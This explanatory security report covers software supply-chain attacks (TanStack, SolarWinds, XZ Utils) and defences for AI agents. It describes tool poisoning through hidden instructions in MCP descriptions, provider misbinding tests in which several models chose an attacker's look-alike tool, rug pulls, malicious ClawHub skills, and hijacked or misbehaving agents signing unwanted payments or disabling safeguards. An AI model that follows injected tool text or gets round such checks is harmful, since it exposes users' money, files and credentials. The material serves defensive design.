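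The build records were accurate. They identified the expected build service, the official repository, the release workflow and the main branch. A policy like the one for the payment program would have accepted all 84 versions, because every field it checks had the right value.

The malware stole credentials from developers' computers and build machines, then used them to infect other packages that the victims maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, but TanStack's own systems raised no alarm. The project admitted that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. Revoking the certificates was of little use because they expired within minutes. TanStack instead marked the malicious versions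 as deprecated, and npm removed them.

Twenty minutes was too slow to protect Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malware first ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC, one minute after the attackers began publishing. The company replaced the credentials it thought the malware had taken, but missed one. Three days later, an intruder used that credential to download all of the company's source code, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. An outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code the company delivers to users.

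### The dispute over Level 3

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026) of the security company StepSecurity reported that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations and called this the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested packages. VentureBeat repeated the Level 3 claim for all 84 package versions. If these reports were right, SLSA's highest build level had failed to stop the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

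The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in build records reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted service and an authentic record but not isolation between builds. The project concluded that real Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route. The outsider's job could not have altered a cache that the release job used, and the release job could not have reached the signing identity.

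SLSA has an interest in defending its levels, but its specification supports the reply. The specification lists cache poisoning as a threat that Level 3 addresses, and it forbids builds from accessing the secrets used to authenticate their records. The reports had treated a valid attestation as proof that a build met a given level, but the level depends on how the build service works.

This defence is less comforting for users. If security specialists could mistake a Level 2 record for a Level 3 one, so could a company deciding which packages its agents may install. Also, nobody had shown in practice that a Level 3 service would withstand the same attackers. That claim follows from the specification's requirements, and a service that let the attack through would, by definition, not have been at Level 3.

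The SLSA project also conceded that a build record cannot show whether the code that ran was the code the producer intended. Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting record can undo the damage. Level 3 would not have stopped the outsider's code from running with the project's privileges, and such code can do other harm, like stealing publishing credentials.

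Developers using GitHub Actions, the build service that TanStack used, reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Users then rely less on each developer and more on whoever controls the shared workflow.

GitHub changed two defaults the following month. GitHub (2026) announced that the standard component for fetching source code would refuse common patterns that run an outsider's unreviewed code with full privileges. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), certain jobs that outsiders can trigger can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. A few projects have to reorganise their workflows to keep the speed advantage of caching. These changes make the first two failures less likely, but malicious code that reaches a release job by another route could still use the job's token.

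### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service compromised SolarWinds, an American company that sells network management software. They placed a program on its build system that inserted malicious code each time the product was built, while the source code in the repository stayed clean. SolarWinds signed the malicious updates and began sending them out in March. About 18,000 customers received them, and the attack was not discovered until December.

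TanStack's attackers got into one project's jobs on a shared service, but the SolarWinds intruders were inside the build system itself, where Level 3 is less useful. SLSA says that its higher levels would have made it harder for them to forge a record and remain on the system, but it also warns that Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the build service. An intruder who controls the service could have it sign a valid record for a malicious file. A second build on separate machines would have been a more direct remedy, because a clean build would have produced a different file.

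XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became a maintainer, then released versions in February and March 2024 with a hidden back door that could have given its author access to many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door about five weeks after the first malicious release while investigating why remote logins had become half a second slower. Most servers had not yet installed the new versions.

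In the XZ Utils attack, the maintainer Jia Tan appears to have been the attacker from the start, although Adventures in Nodeland groups the case with attacks that compromise a maintainer. The attacker didn't need to steal a key or a session, and a signature that identified Jia Tan as the publisher would have been correct.

A build record could still have helped a little. Part of the back door was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it was only in the archive that Jia Tan released. If users had accepted only archives that a hosted service built from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository too, where other people could have read it. That would have made discovery more likely, but an experienced maintainer might have hidden the script there just as well.

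### Controls beyond the build record

Four further controls address what a build record leaves out. The table gives their likely effect in each case, along with that of Level 3:

| Control | TanStack | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build Level 3 | Blocks this route | Harder to attack, but no help if the intruder controls the service | Exposes the script missing from the repository | Changes to the build service |
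| Independent rebuild | Files differ | Files differ | Files differ only if the rebuild starts from the repository | A second build system and repeatable builds |
| Two-person source review | No effect, as the approved source was clean | No effect, as the source was clean | A chance to notice the back door | A second qualified reviewer |
| Alert on releases from failed jobs | Warns within minutes | No effect | No effect | Little |
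| One-week wait before installing | Avoids the malicious versions | No effect | No effect | Late security fixes |

### Building the software twice

A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce exactly the same file. Many builds are not, for example because they insert the current time into the file. If a build is reproducible, an independent party called a rebuilder can repeat it on its own machines and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, something went wrong, but the comparison does not show which build was at fault.

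The benefit is easiest to see next to the earlier arithmetic of trusted signers. Suppose each of two build services has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, and the failures are independent. If the policy accepts a program from either service, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 1%. If it accepts a program only when both produce the same file, an attacker has to compromise both, and the chance of that is:

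0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000

Independence among rebuilders is hard to achieve. SLSA gives the example of rebuilders that all run the same software, so one vulnerability lets an attacker compromise them all. Rebuilding also cannot detect malicious source code or a malicious library, because every honest rebuilder will include it.

Go shows that the method can work on a large scale. Its users normally download packages through an intermediary, which SLSA says they trust because anyone can reproduce its output and a public database of hashes ensures that everyone gets the same file. The method is harder to apply to software whose source code is secret. The owner must either show the code to outside rebuilders or run several independent build systems, and SLSA describes the second option as probably too expensive. SolarWinds and the supplier of the payment program would both have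 faced this choice.

When the files cannot be made to match exactly, a rebuilder can still publish its own version. The SLSA project points out that users of such a version would have avoided TanStack's altered cache. But they would depend on the rebuilder to protect its own systems and release security fixes promptly.

### Evidence that somebody reviewed the source

Source attestations apply the same idea to the source code, before the build. The system that stores the code signs a statement about how each revision was created, and a policy can require this statement along with the build record. SLSA has four source levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a reliable history with signed evidence of who changed what. At Level 3, the system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, such as mandatory tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

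Level 4 is the control most directly relevant to XZ Utils, but it would have required an overstretched volunteer project to find a second person with the time and skill to examine everything. Even then, a reviewer cannot easily judge a file of compressed test data by looking at it. By its own account, SLSA does not address collusion between two people, reviewers who are tricked, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them, so an attestation proves that someone approved a change but not that they reviewed it well.

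SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. Prompt injection can change what a coding agent does even when its identity and code are fixed, so exempting an agent that appears to qualify could let an outsider change the source code. SLSA also warns that someone who controls a reviewing bot as well as their own account can approve their own changes. An organisation that wants the protection of Level 4 should therefore not count an agent as one of the two people.

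### Alerts and waiting periods

Both jobs that published TanStack's malicious packages failed because the malware had broken the tests. A failed release job should not publish anything, so this was a clear warning sign. Standard tools for verifying SLSA records do not check whether the job succeeded. The SLSA project estimates that an alert on releases from failed jobs could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic because outsiders noticed within 20 minutes, although TanStack might have reacted faster to its own alert. An attacker who avoided breaking the tests would not have triggered the alert.

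Waiting before installing a new version gives researchers time to find malware in it. npm and pnpm, another tool for installing JavaScript packages, let users refuse versions younger than a chosen age. Even a one-day wait would have protected TanStack's users. OpenAI's signing job lacked such a setting when it downloaded the malicious version of Axios. Waiting doesn't protect against an attack that stays hidden for weeks, and it delays fixes for known vulnerabilities unless someone makes an exception for urgent ones.

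Adventures in Nodeland also proposes that a second maintainer should approve each release of the most popular packages. If the registry had required this approval to come from outside the release job, the requirement would also have stopped TanStack's attackers, because the job's token would not have been enough to publish. But some very widely used packages have only one maintainer.

A week's wait is little trouble for the accounts agent, because its few programs rarely change and an administrator can approve an urgent fix early. A coding agent, though, may install several new packages in an afternoon. The waiting period then has to be enforced by something the agent cannot reconfigure, such as an internal copy of the registry that withholds new versions. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could switch the setting off and install the attacker's package within a minute of its release.

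## Signed tools and tool registries for agents

Many agent tools are packages that developers download from registries like npm, so the checks on publishers, certificates and build records apply to them too. But an agent's tool differs from an ordinary program in two ways. The model chooses tools based on their names and descriptions, so an attacker who controls that text can influence the agent without changing any code. A tool may also run on somebody else's server, where the server's owner can change it without anyone downloading a new file.

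### Descriptions that the model reads

An MCP server defines each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. The agent's software adds these definitions to the model's input. An instruction hidden in one tool's description can therefore change how the agent uses its other tools, even if the agent never calls that tool.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this tool poisoning. It cites MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers, in which attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. It also cites a survey of 177,436 tools, in which the share of tools that can change something outside the agent, rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A poisoned description can do more harm when the agent's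 other tools can make such changes.

A signature on a program file covers a tool's description only if the description is inside the file. A remote server sends its descriptions over the network, so the publisher has to sign them separately. That signature stops outsiders from altering the text, but a malicious publisher can still sign a poisoned description, so someone has to review the text before it reaches the model.

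### When two providers use the same tool name

MCP requires tool names to be unique within each server but not across servers. If two of the accounts agent's servers both offer a tool called "send_payment", the name does not determine which one receives the request. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) measures how often a request goes to the wrong server, an error it calls provider misbinding.

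In the experiment, an agent had access to a legitimate server, whose tool fetched and stored a dataset, and to an attacker's server. The attacker controlled only the malicious tool and its definition, not the model, the agent's software or the legitimate server. The malicious tool had either the same name as the real one or an unrelated name. Its description was unrelated, copied from the real tool, or embellished with claims such as official approval. Its inputs either suited the task or did not. These variations gave 12 conditions (2 × 3 × 2). In each condition, each of five models received ten versions of the same request, five times per version, for a total of 3,000 trials.

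The table shows how often each model chose the malicious tool in four of the conditions, with the share of trials in which it asked the user for clarification in brackets:

| Malicious tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, unsuitable inputs | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (20%) | 2% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Same name, copied description, unsuitable inputs | 0% (22%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (46%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
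| Same name, copied description, suitable inputs | 6% (94%) | 100% (0%) | 84% (16%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Unrelated name, embellished description, suitable inputs | 0% (22%) | 50% (0%) | 42% (56%) | 4% (0%) | 20% (0%) |

Copying the name alone had almost no effect. When the name and description both matched, making the inputs suitable raised the average rate from 0% to 78%. Although half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, three models chose the malicious tool every time.

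When all three elements matched, the two tools looked nearly identical to the model, and a random choice would have picked the malicious one only about half the time. The consistent result probably reflects something incidental, such as the order of the tools in the list, so another client might produce a very different rate. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user, which is safer, but a user who sees two identical entries may have no better basis for choosing than the model.

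Offering more malicious tools had mixed effects. When the name and inputs matched but the description didn't, offering ten malicious tools instead of one raised Qwen's rate from 40% to 100% but lowered DeepSeek's from 28% to zero. Anbiaee and colleagues tested only one task and caution that the rates may differ for other tools and models.

One recommended defence is to tie each tool to a verified provider, such as through signed definitions or identifiers that include the provider. The accounts agent's gateway could identify the payment tool by both its name and the supplier's key. A simpler defence is to stop the agent from connecting to unapproved servers, because the attack works only if the agent can see both tools.

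### Changes after approval

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives an example of what security researchers call a rug pull. A user approves a wallpaper tool because it only downloads pictures and changes the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on its server, and the tool begins searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user is not asked to approve it again.

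The usual defence is pinning. When the operator approves a tool, the host (the application that runs the agent) stores a hash of the tool's definition. Before each call, the host hashes the current definition and compares the two. Acharya and Gupta express the rule formally. For every call to a tool t at step i:

defᵢ(t) = def_approved(t)

Pinning would have caught the malicious server in the NSA's WhatsApp example, which replaced a harmless instruction after the user had approved it.

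The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) combines pinning with signatures. The publisher signs the tool's name, description, schema, version and required permissions. The host verifies this signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and asks for approval again if the definition changes. A separate policy engine can also allow or refuse each call based on context such as the user, the time and the file requested. Bhatt and colleagues designed ETDI to defend against providers that imitate a trusted tool or alter an approved one, and they assume that the user and the host are trustworthy.

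Their wallpaper example shows a weakness in this defence, because the provider can change the code without changing the definition. ETDI can include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. But the wallpaper tool could upload documents without changing that contract. If the tool runs on the company's own machine, a hash rule on the program file would block the changed code, which is a good reason to run sensitive tools locally where possible.

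Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but no measurements. They acknowledge that policy checks add delay, that publishers and operators must manage keys securely, and that users may struggle to understand what they are approving. Someone must also verify that hosts and servers enforce the policy.

### A signed record for each tool

Acharya and Gupta propose that each server publish a signed record for every tool t:

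TAR(t) = Sign(H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t))

TAR stands for tool attestation record, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the fields. The server signs the result with its private key.

| Field | Content | Use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(def(t)) | Hash of the tool's definition | Detects a changed name, description or schema | New code behind the same definition |
| version(t) | Version number | Detects a return to an older, possibly vulnerable version | Changes made without a new number |
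| timestamp | Time of signing | Shows the age of the record | A false time, since the server supplies it |
| deps(t) | Hash of the libraries the tool depends on | Detects an added or altered library | A remote server that runs different libraries from those it reports |

Before each call, the host verifies the signature, compares the definition with the approved hash, checks that the version number has not decreased, and compares the libraries' hashes with a list of known good ones. None of these checks uses the timestamp, although a host could use it to reject very old records.

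The record also has no hash of the tool's code, so a local tool still needs a signature or a hash rule for its program file. An intruder who takes over the server can sign a new record with the server's key. The signature on that record is valid, so the agent has to rely on the approved hash to detect the change.

The library hash could have exposed the malicious version of Axios in an honest server's tool. But the hash changes with every library update, so somebody has to keep the list of good hashes current. Acharya and Gupta also propose a log of all these records, similar to Certificate Transparency.

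They have not built the system, but they estimate that checking the record would add less than 2 milliseconds to a call, while a model typically takes between half a second and five seconds to respond. The record is part of a larger framework that they say covers 21 of 23 known types of attack. They acknowledge that this figure, which comes from matching defences to attacks on paper, is theoretical.

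### Admission from publisher to gateway

These checks can be combined into an admission process. For the accounts agent's payment tool, it could work as follows:

1. **The publisher signs.** The supplier signs the program file and the tool's definition, including its description and the permissions it needs.
2. **The registry lists the tool.** The registry's operator checks the supplier's identity, tests the tool and publishes the signed definition.
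3. **The host checks.** It verifies the signature with the key it expects for this supplier and compares the definition with any version already pinned.
4. **The operator approves.** A person reads the description, decides whether the accounts agent needs the tool, and approves that exact definition, which the host then pins.
5. **The gateway refuses everything else.** It forwards calls only to approved tools on approved servers, and only while their definitions match the pinned hashes.

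A poisoned tool description can take effect as soon as the model reads it, so the host has to finish its checks and the operator has to approve the tool before the description reaches the model. As with other allowlists, the agent should not be able to approve tools or edit the registry.

A registry saves each organisation from investigating every publisher, but anyone who can alter its entries may be able to get a malicious tool accepted by every organisation that relies on it. Pinning limits this danger for tools already in use, but it doesn't help with a new tool because the operator has no earlier version to compare it with.

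### Certificates tied to a set of tools

An agent can also gain new tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example in which an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code obtains a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The certificate remains valid because it identifies the agent and contains no information about the browser.

Zhou's solution is to include a hash of the complete tool list in the agent's certificate:

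H = SHA-256({(name, version, code hash, permissions) for each tool})

Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the current tool list and compares the hash with the certificate. If anyone has added, removed or changed a tool, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises a new certificate. The current list has to come from a reliable source. A gateway is more reliable than the agent's own software, which could report the old list if an attacker took it over.

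The threat model assumes that the attacker can control the network, take over some agents, create others and change their tools, but cannot compromise any CA, person or organisation that issues certificates. The assumption about issuers is substantial, given what happened at DigiNotar and DigiCert.

Zhou built the system and found that it was fast. Hashing ten tools took about 5 microseconds, and verifying a chain of certificates took about 97. In a five-agent research assistant, the certificate checks and a signed log of the agents' interactions added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly a minute. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. But the staged attacks broke rules that the system was designed to enforce, so the test shows that the checks work, not how well they would stop attackers who look for a way around them.

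For closed-source tools, the code hash covers only public details such as the name, version and schema. Zhou suggests detecting hidden changes by rerunning the same input and comparing the outputs, but this would be hard with models whose outputs vary between runs. On a scale where 1 means identical text, repeated outputs had an average similarity of 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou also concedes that listing a code-execution tool doesn't reveal what code the agent will run, which is an instance of the interpreter problem.

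Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year and considers the overhead negligible, since each takes less than 100 microseconds of computing time. This excludes human review, which at ten minutes per change would take about 87 hours a year, slightly more than maintaining hash rules for the machine with 40 programs. Zhou proposes automatic renewal and certificates that cover a range of versions, but these save time by letting some changes through without review.

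### Permitted tools on each server

A company may need only a few of a server's tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that Metere's company, Enclawed, built to let its agent use Google's Gmail server without being able to delete messages. The agent can call only the tools listed for that server, even if the server offers others.

The system also checks a signed statement from the server that names its publisher and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The signing key must be on a list that nobody can change after startup. Metere assumes an attacker can inject instructions into the model's input and set up a server with a valid web certificate, but cannot forge signatures or alter the list. The stricter edition refuses a server that fails the check, while the open edition only warns.

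Google does not publish such a statement for its Gmail server. In the example that motivated Enclawed, all the protection therefore comes from Enclawed's own signed local configuration file, which names the server and the permitted tools.

In Metere's largest test, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names intended to get past the list and 14,378 forged statements. The system rejected them all, which is not very surprising because it accepts only exact matches and the model didn't have a signing key. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it showed that an earlier version would accept a valid statement copied from another server, a fault Metere then fixed.

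The list contains names, not hashes, so the system does not detect changes to a permitted tool's description. Metere leaves this to a separate monitor. The statements have no expiry date, and a compromised signing key cannot be revoked online. The system also does not stop an approved server from misusing its permitted tools.

The three designs therefore respond differently to the same event:

| Event | ETDI | Tool list in the agent's certificate | Permitted tools on each server |
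|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool appears | Asks the user | Refuses access until someone authorises a new certificate | Refuses calls unless the tool is on the list |
| An approved tool's description changes | Asks the user again | Refuses access if the hash covers the description | Allows calls if the name is unchanged |
| Code changes on a remote server but the definition doesn't | Does not detect it | Does not detect it from the hash | Does not detect it |
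| A hijacked agent misuses a permitted tool | Refuses only if a policy forbids the call | Helps investigators trace it afterwards | Allows it |

ETDI's pinned definitions and Metere's lists would work well together, since pinning detects changed descriptions and a list keeps unnecessary tools away from the agent. Neither would detect new code on a remote server.

### The Windows agent registry

Microsoft is building several of these controls into Windows. Its 2025 design requires each MCP server in the central Windows registry to have signed code, fixed tool definitions, security-tested interfaces, a verifiable package identity and a declaration of the privileges it needs. A Windows proxy carries all traffic between agents and servers, and the user approves each combination of client and tool.

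Microsoft said these requirements would prevent attacks like tool poisoning. That overstates the protection, because a tool's description can be malicious from the start and remain fixed, or the publisher can make it malicious in the next signed version.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed by a trusted source, so that Microsoft can revoke and block malicious or badly behaved ones. Each agent runs under its own account with limited permissions. Revocation can remove an agent whose software is harmful, but it is a poor response to prompt injection, because a hijacked agent runs genuine software and blocking its signature would disable the same agent for everyone.

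The registry entered public preview in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025). Winaero's *Windows 11 Build 26220.7344 (Dev/Beta) Introduces Model Context Protocol* reports that it reached testers in two Windows Insider channels. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation still described it as a prerelease product that might change substantially. By October, Microsoft had also announced *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a system for policy-driven containment of agents on Windows 11.

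In the preview, a contained server runs in a separate Windows session under a separate account and cannot directly reach the user's files, settings, passwords or open applications. Its package must list its tools, which gives Windows a fixed definition for comparison. The server must also be a compiled program, so a publisher can't submit a Python script and rely on an approved interpreter to run it.

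But a contained server can still use the internet and start other programs in its own session. It can also read any folder that the user has approved for another server in the same host application, because Windows grants the permission to the application rather than to the server, according to Microsoft's documentation.

Suppose the invoice reader and a currency converter both serve the accounts agent. When the user lets the invoice reader open the Documents folder, the converter gets the same access. If the converter is malicious, it can send the documents to a stranger, even though its signature is valid and its tool definition hasn't changed. The 2025 design called for much narrower approval, for individual tools and resources. Until Windows offers that, a company could run the converter under a different host application that has no access to files.

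Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* says that Windows runs all servers in the registry in containment by default. The preview documentation makes an exception for MCP bundles, a simpler package format that cannot yet run in containment. Users can run these servers by turning on a setting that reduces protections. A publisher that doesn't meet the packaging requirements can therefore get more access to the user's session than one that does. An organisation that wants containment should keep this setting off and prevent agents from changing it.

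### ClawHub, a marketplace without signing or review

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It offers skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads to learn a task. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there. ClawHub listed skills without requiring a signature or reviewing them first.

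In *ClawHavoc* (2026), Koi Security reported an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills, about 12%, and linked 335 of them to a single campaign. The attackers disguised these skills as useful software, such as cryptocurrency tools, and included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was malware. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. OpenClaw responded by letting users report suspicious skills and soon began scanning skills with VirusTotal.

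Mandatory signatures would have made it easier to link the 335 skills and remove them together, if the attackers had signed them all with the same identity. Signatures would not have made the instructions safe, and Fox Tempest's business shows that criminals can obtain them under false names. A reviewer who asked why a skill needed an unrelated download would have had a better chance of stopping the campaign.

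An execution allowlist could have stopped the fake prerequisite from starting. On the accounts agent's machine, the malware would not have been among the 40 approved programs. The allowlist wouldn't have blocked the skill itself, because a skill can consist entirely of text. It also wouldn't have stopped the agent from misusing an approved program if a skill told it to.

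## Signed actions and mandates

Allowlists and signed tools determine which programs an agent can use, but not what it does with them. Signed actions add a check on each request. The request must carry a valid signature and must usually also fit a mandate, a signed grant that states what the agent may do, within which limits and until when. A company can then approve its payment program and still refuse a particular payment.

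### From a mandate to a payment

Suppose the finance manager wants the accounts agent to pay routine invoices through a gateway that controls access to the payment program. One payment could go like this:

1. The manager signs a mandate that contains the agent's public key, the name of the payment tool, a list of suppliers with their account numbers, a limit of £5,000 a day and an expiry date.
2. The agent requests a payment of £1,200 to a supplier, gives the request a unique number and signs it with its own key.
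3. The gateway verifies the manager's signature on the mandate and the agent's signature on the request.
4. The gateway compares the payee, account number and amount with the mandate. It also checks that the payment keeps the day's total under £5,000, and that the mandate has not expired and the manager has not revoked it.
5. The gateway refuses the request if it has already accepted one with the same number. Otherwise, anyone who copied a valid request could send it again.
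6. The gateway forwards the request or refuses it, and adds the outcome to a log.

Each gateway can verify a signature or an expiry date independently, because it needs only the mandate, a public key and a clock. Limits on spending and reuse are harder to enforce, because the mandate doesn't change when the agent uses it. If the company runs two gateways with separate records, the agent can spend £5,000 through each. Even a single gateway has to reserve the money before it forwards a payment. Otherwise, two requests for £5,000 that arrive together could both pass before the gateway has counted either.

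The reuse check blocks a copy of an old request, but it blocks a new request to pay the same invoice again only if the gateway also records invoice numbers.

### Capabilities and macaroons

The idea behind signed mandates is much older than AI agents. In computer security, a capability is a token that lets its holder do a particular thing. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) traces signed mandates back to capability systems and to macaroons, a kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014.

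A macaroon includes a list of conditions, called caveats, such as "only this folder" or "only before noon". The service that issues it has a secret key K and uses a keyed hash function, HMAC, to compute a code from the token's identifier. Each caveat c then produces a new code from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The token includes only the latest code, which is all its holder needs to add a caveat. Someone who receives the narrower token can't remove the caveat, because they would have to reverse the hash function to recover the earlier code. An agent could therefore add a caveat to its own macaroon and pass the result to a helper agent, which would get less authority than the first agent.

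Macaroons are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it wherever its caveats allow. A mandate that contains the agent's public key is safer because the thief also needs the agent's private key. Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret K, which would let them create new tokens. A bank or an auditor can verify a mandate with the manager's public key, which doesn't let them forge one.

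### Who can use the signing key

Suppose first that the accounts agent's own software holds the signing key and signs whatever the model requests. A hijacked agent can then sign a payment to the attacker, and a misbehaving agent can sign one for a disputed invoice. The company can use the signatures to identify which agent to suspend, but not to determine whether anyone wanted the payments. Keeping the key in a hardware module would not help, because the agent could still ask the module to sign.

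A separate gateway could instead hold the key and sign a request for the bank only after checking it against the mandate. A hijacked or misbehaving agent then can't obtain a signature for a payment to an unlisted account. It can still obtain one for any payment that fits the rules, including a payment for goods that never arrived, which could be very useful to an attacker who controls an approved supplier. An agent could also split a large payment into several small ones to get around a limit on each payment, so the mandate needs a limit on the daily total as well. The gateway becomes an attractive target because anyone who takes it over can sign payments without the checks.

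In the strictest arrangement, a person holds the signing key and approves each action, but that person may know only what is on the screen. If the agent's software writes the summary of the action, a hijacked agent can describe a payment to the attacker as the electricity bill. Separate software should therefore display the payee, account and amount from the exact request the person is about to sign. Even then, a misbehaving agent could fail to mention that the company is disputing the invoice.

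| Who controls the key | What a hijacked agent can get signed | What a misbehaving agent can get signed | What the signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Anything the attacker wants | Anything the agent attempts | Which agent's key signed |
| A separate gateway | Anything useful to the attacker that fits the rules | Anything that fits the rules, wanted or not | The gateway accepted the request |
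| A person | A harmful request that looks legitimate | An unwanted request, if the person lacks a relevant fact | The person's key approved the request |

A key that the agent can use freely therefore identifies the agent but does not contain it. A company can combine the three arrangements, using the agent's key for identification, a gateway for routine payments and a person for unusual ones.

### Mandato

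Mandato, which Racioppi is developing at the Italian company Hyperlabs, combines them in this way. Its name and structure come from the civil-law contract of mandate, under which one person acts on behalf of another. Racioppi defines a mandate as:

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier |
| P | The principal, meaning the person or organisation that grants the authority |
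| A | The agent, identified by its keys, its deployment and its model version |
| Σ | The list of grants |
| Γ | Conditions such as the time of day, the session and a declared purpose |
| V | The period of validity |
| D | Whether, and how far, the agent may delegate |
| σ_P | The principal's signature on all the other fields |

Each grant names one tool or family of tools, constraints on its arguments, an optional quota and an oversight class ("auto", "confirm" or "forbid"). Racioppi deliberately kept the constraint language small. It can require an amount to be under £2,000 or a payee to be on a list, but it cannot require that the goods have arrived. In return, each decision is quick and easy to explain.

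Mandato is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. For each tool call, it verifies the mandate and looks for a grant that fits the tool, arguments, conditions and remaining quota. If the grant is marked "auto", Mandato permits the call, and if it is marked "confirm", Mandato first asks a person to confirm. It refuses all other calls. The proxy does not use a language model to decide, so it is not itself vulnerable to prompt injection.

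Under Racioppi's rule as written, a matching "auto" grant permits a call even if a "forbid" grant also matches. If the manager lets the agent pay every listed supplier automatically, then adds a "forbid" grant for one supplier after a dispute, payments to that supplier would continue. App Control avoids this mistake by checking for denials first.

An agent can pass on part of its authority in a sub-mandate, which may only narrow the original mandate. The sub-mandate can't add tools, drop conditions, last longer or change "confirm" to "auto". This resembles adding a caveat to a macaroon, but quotas are harder to enforce. If an agent with £5,000 a day gives three helpers £5,000 each, none of them exceeds the original limit, but together they could spend £15,000. To prevent this, the proxy would have to count all their spending against the original mandate. Racioppi lists the interaction between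 quotas and delegation as an open design question.

The principal can revoke a mandate with another signed message. The proxy refuses every call if its list of revocations is too old. This is a hard-fail approach, which Windows generally did not use for certificates.

The real tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, to stop agents from bypassing it. This works for tools behind those servers, but an agent with a web browser and the company's online banking password could still make a payment without using MCP.

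Racioppi reports no test results. The system is still under construction, from a specification with more than 170 requirements, and the evaluation is only planned. The targets are for the proxy to log every call, even during faults, and in 95% of cases to add a delay of at most 5% of a tool's median running time. Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm requests, how often they abandon them, and, perhaps most importantly, what share of customers' real needs the small constraint language can express. If that share is low, customers will probably write broad grants to keep their agents working.

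Racioppi acknowledges that constraints "bound authority, not judgment". In the worst case, a hijacked agent uses all the authority it was granted. The design mostly does not cover malicious tool servers, although Racioppi recommends an allowlist of servers and checks on the format of their results. It also does not yet resolve conflicts between mandates from different organisations.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

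The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed mandates to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items. A Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, which supplies the payment details, that the agent may pay for them.

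If the user is present, the merchant signs the proposed purchase, including its contents and price. The agent passes the signed proposal to a "trusted surface", a screen the user relies on to display the purchase correctly. The user signs both mandates there. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential. The merchant then checks that the Checkout Mandate has the same hash as the purchase it offered, so the agent can't change the order after the user approves it.

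If the user will be away, they instead sign "open" mandates that set conditions, such as a budget. These mandates include the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider each check the purchase against the user's conditions. The agent's signature alone is not enough, because the agent's authority comes from the mandates the user signed.

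AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. It bars language models from the trusted surface and requires deterministic code for all verification. These choices are sensible because a hijacked agent could otherwise rewrite what the user sees or try to persuade the verifier.

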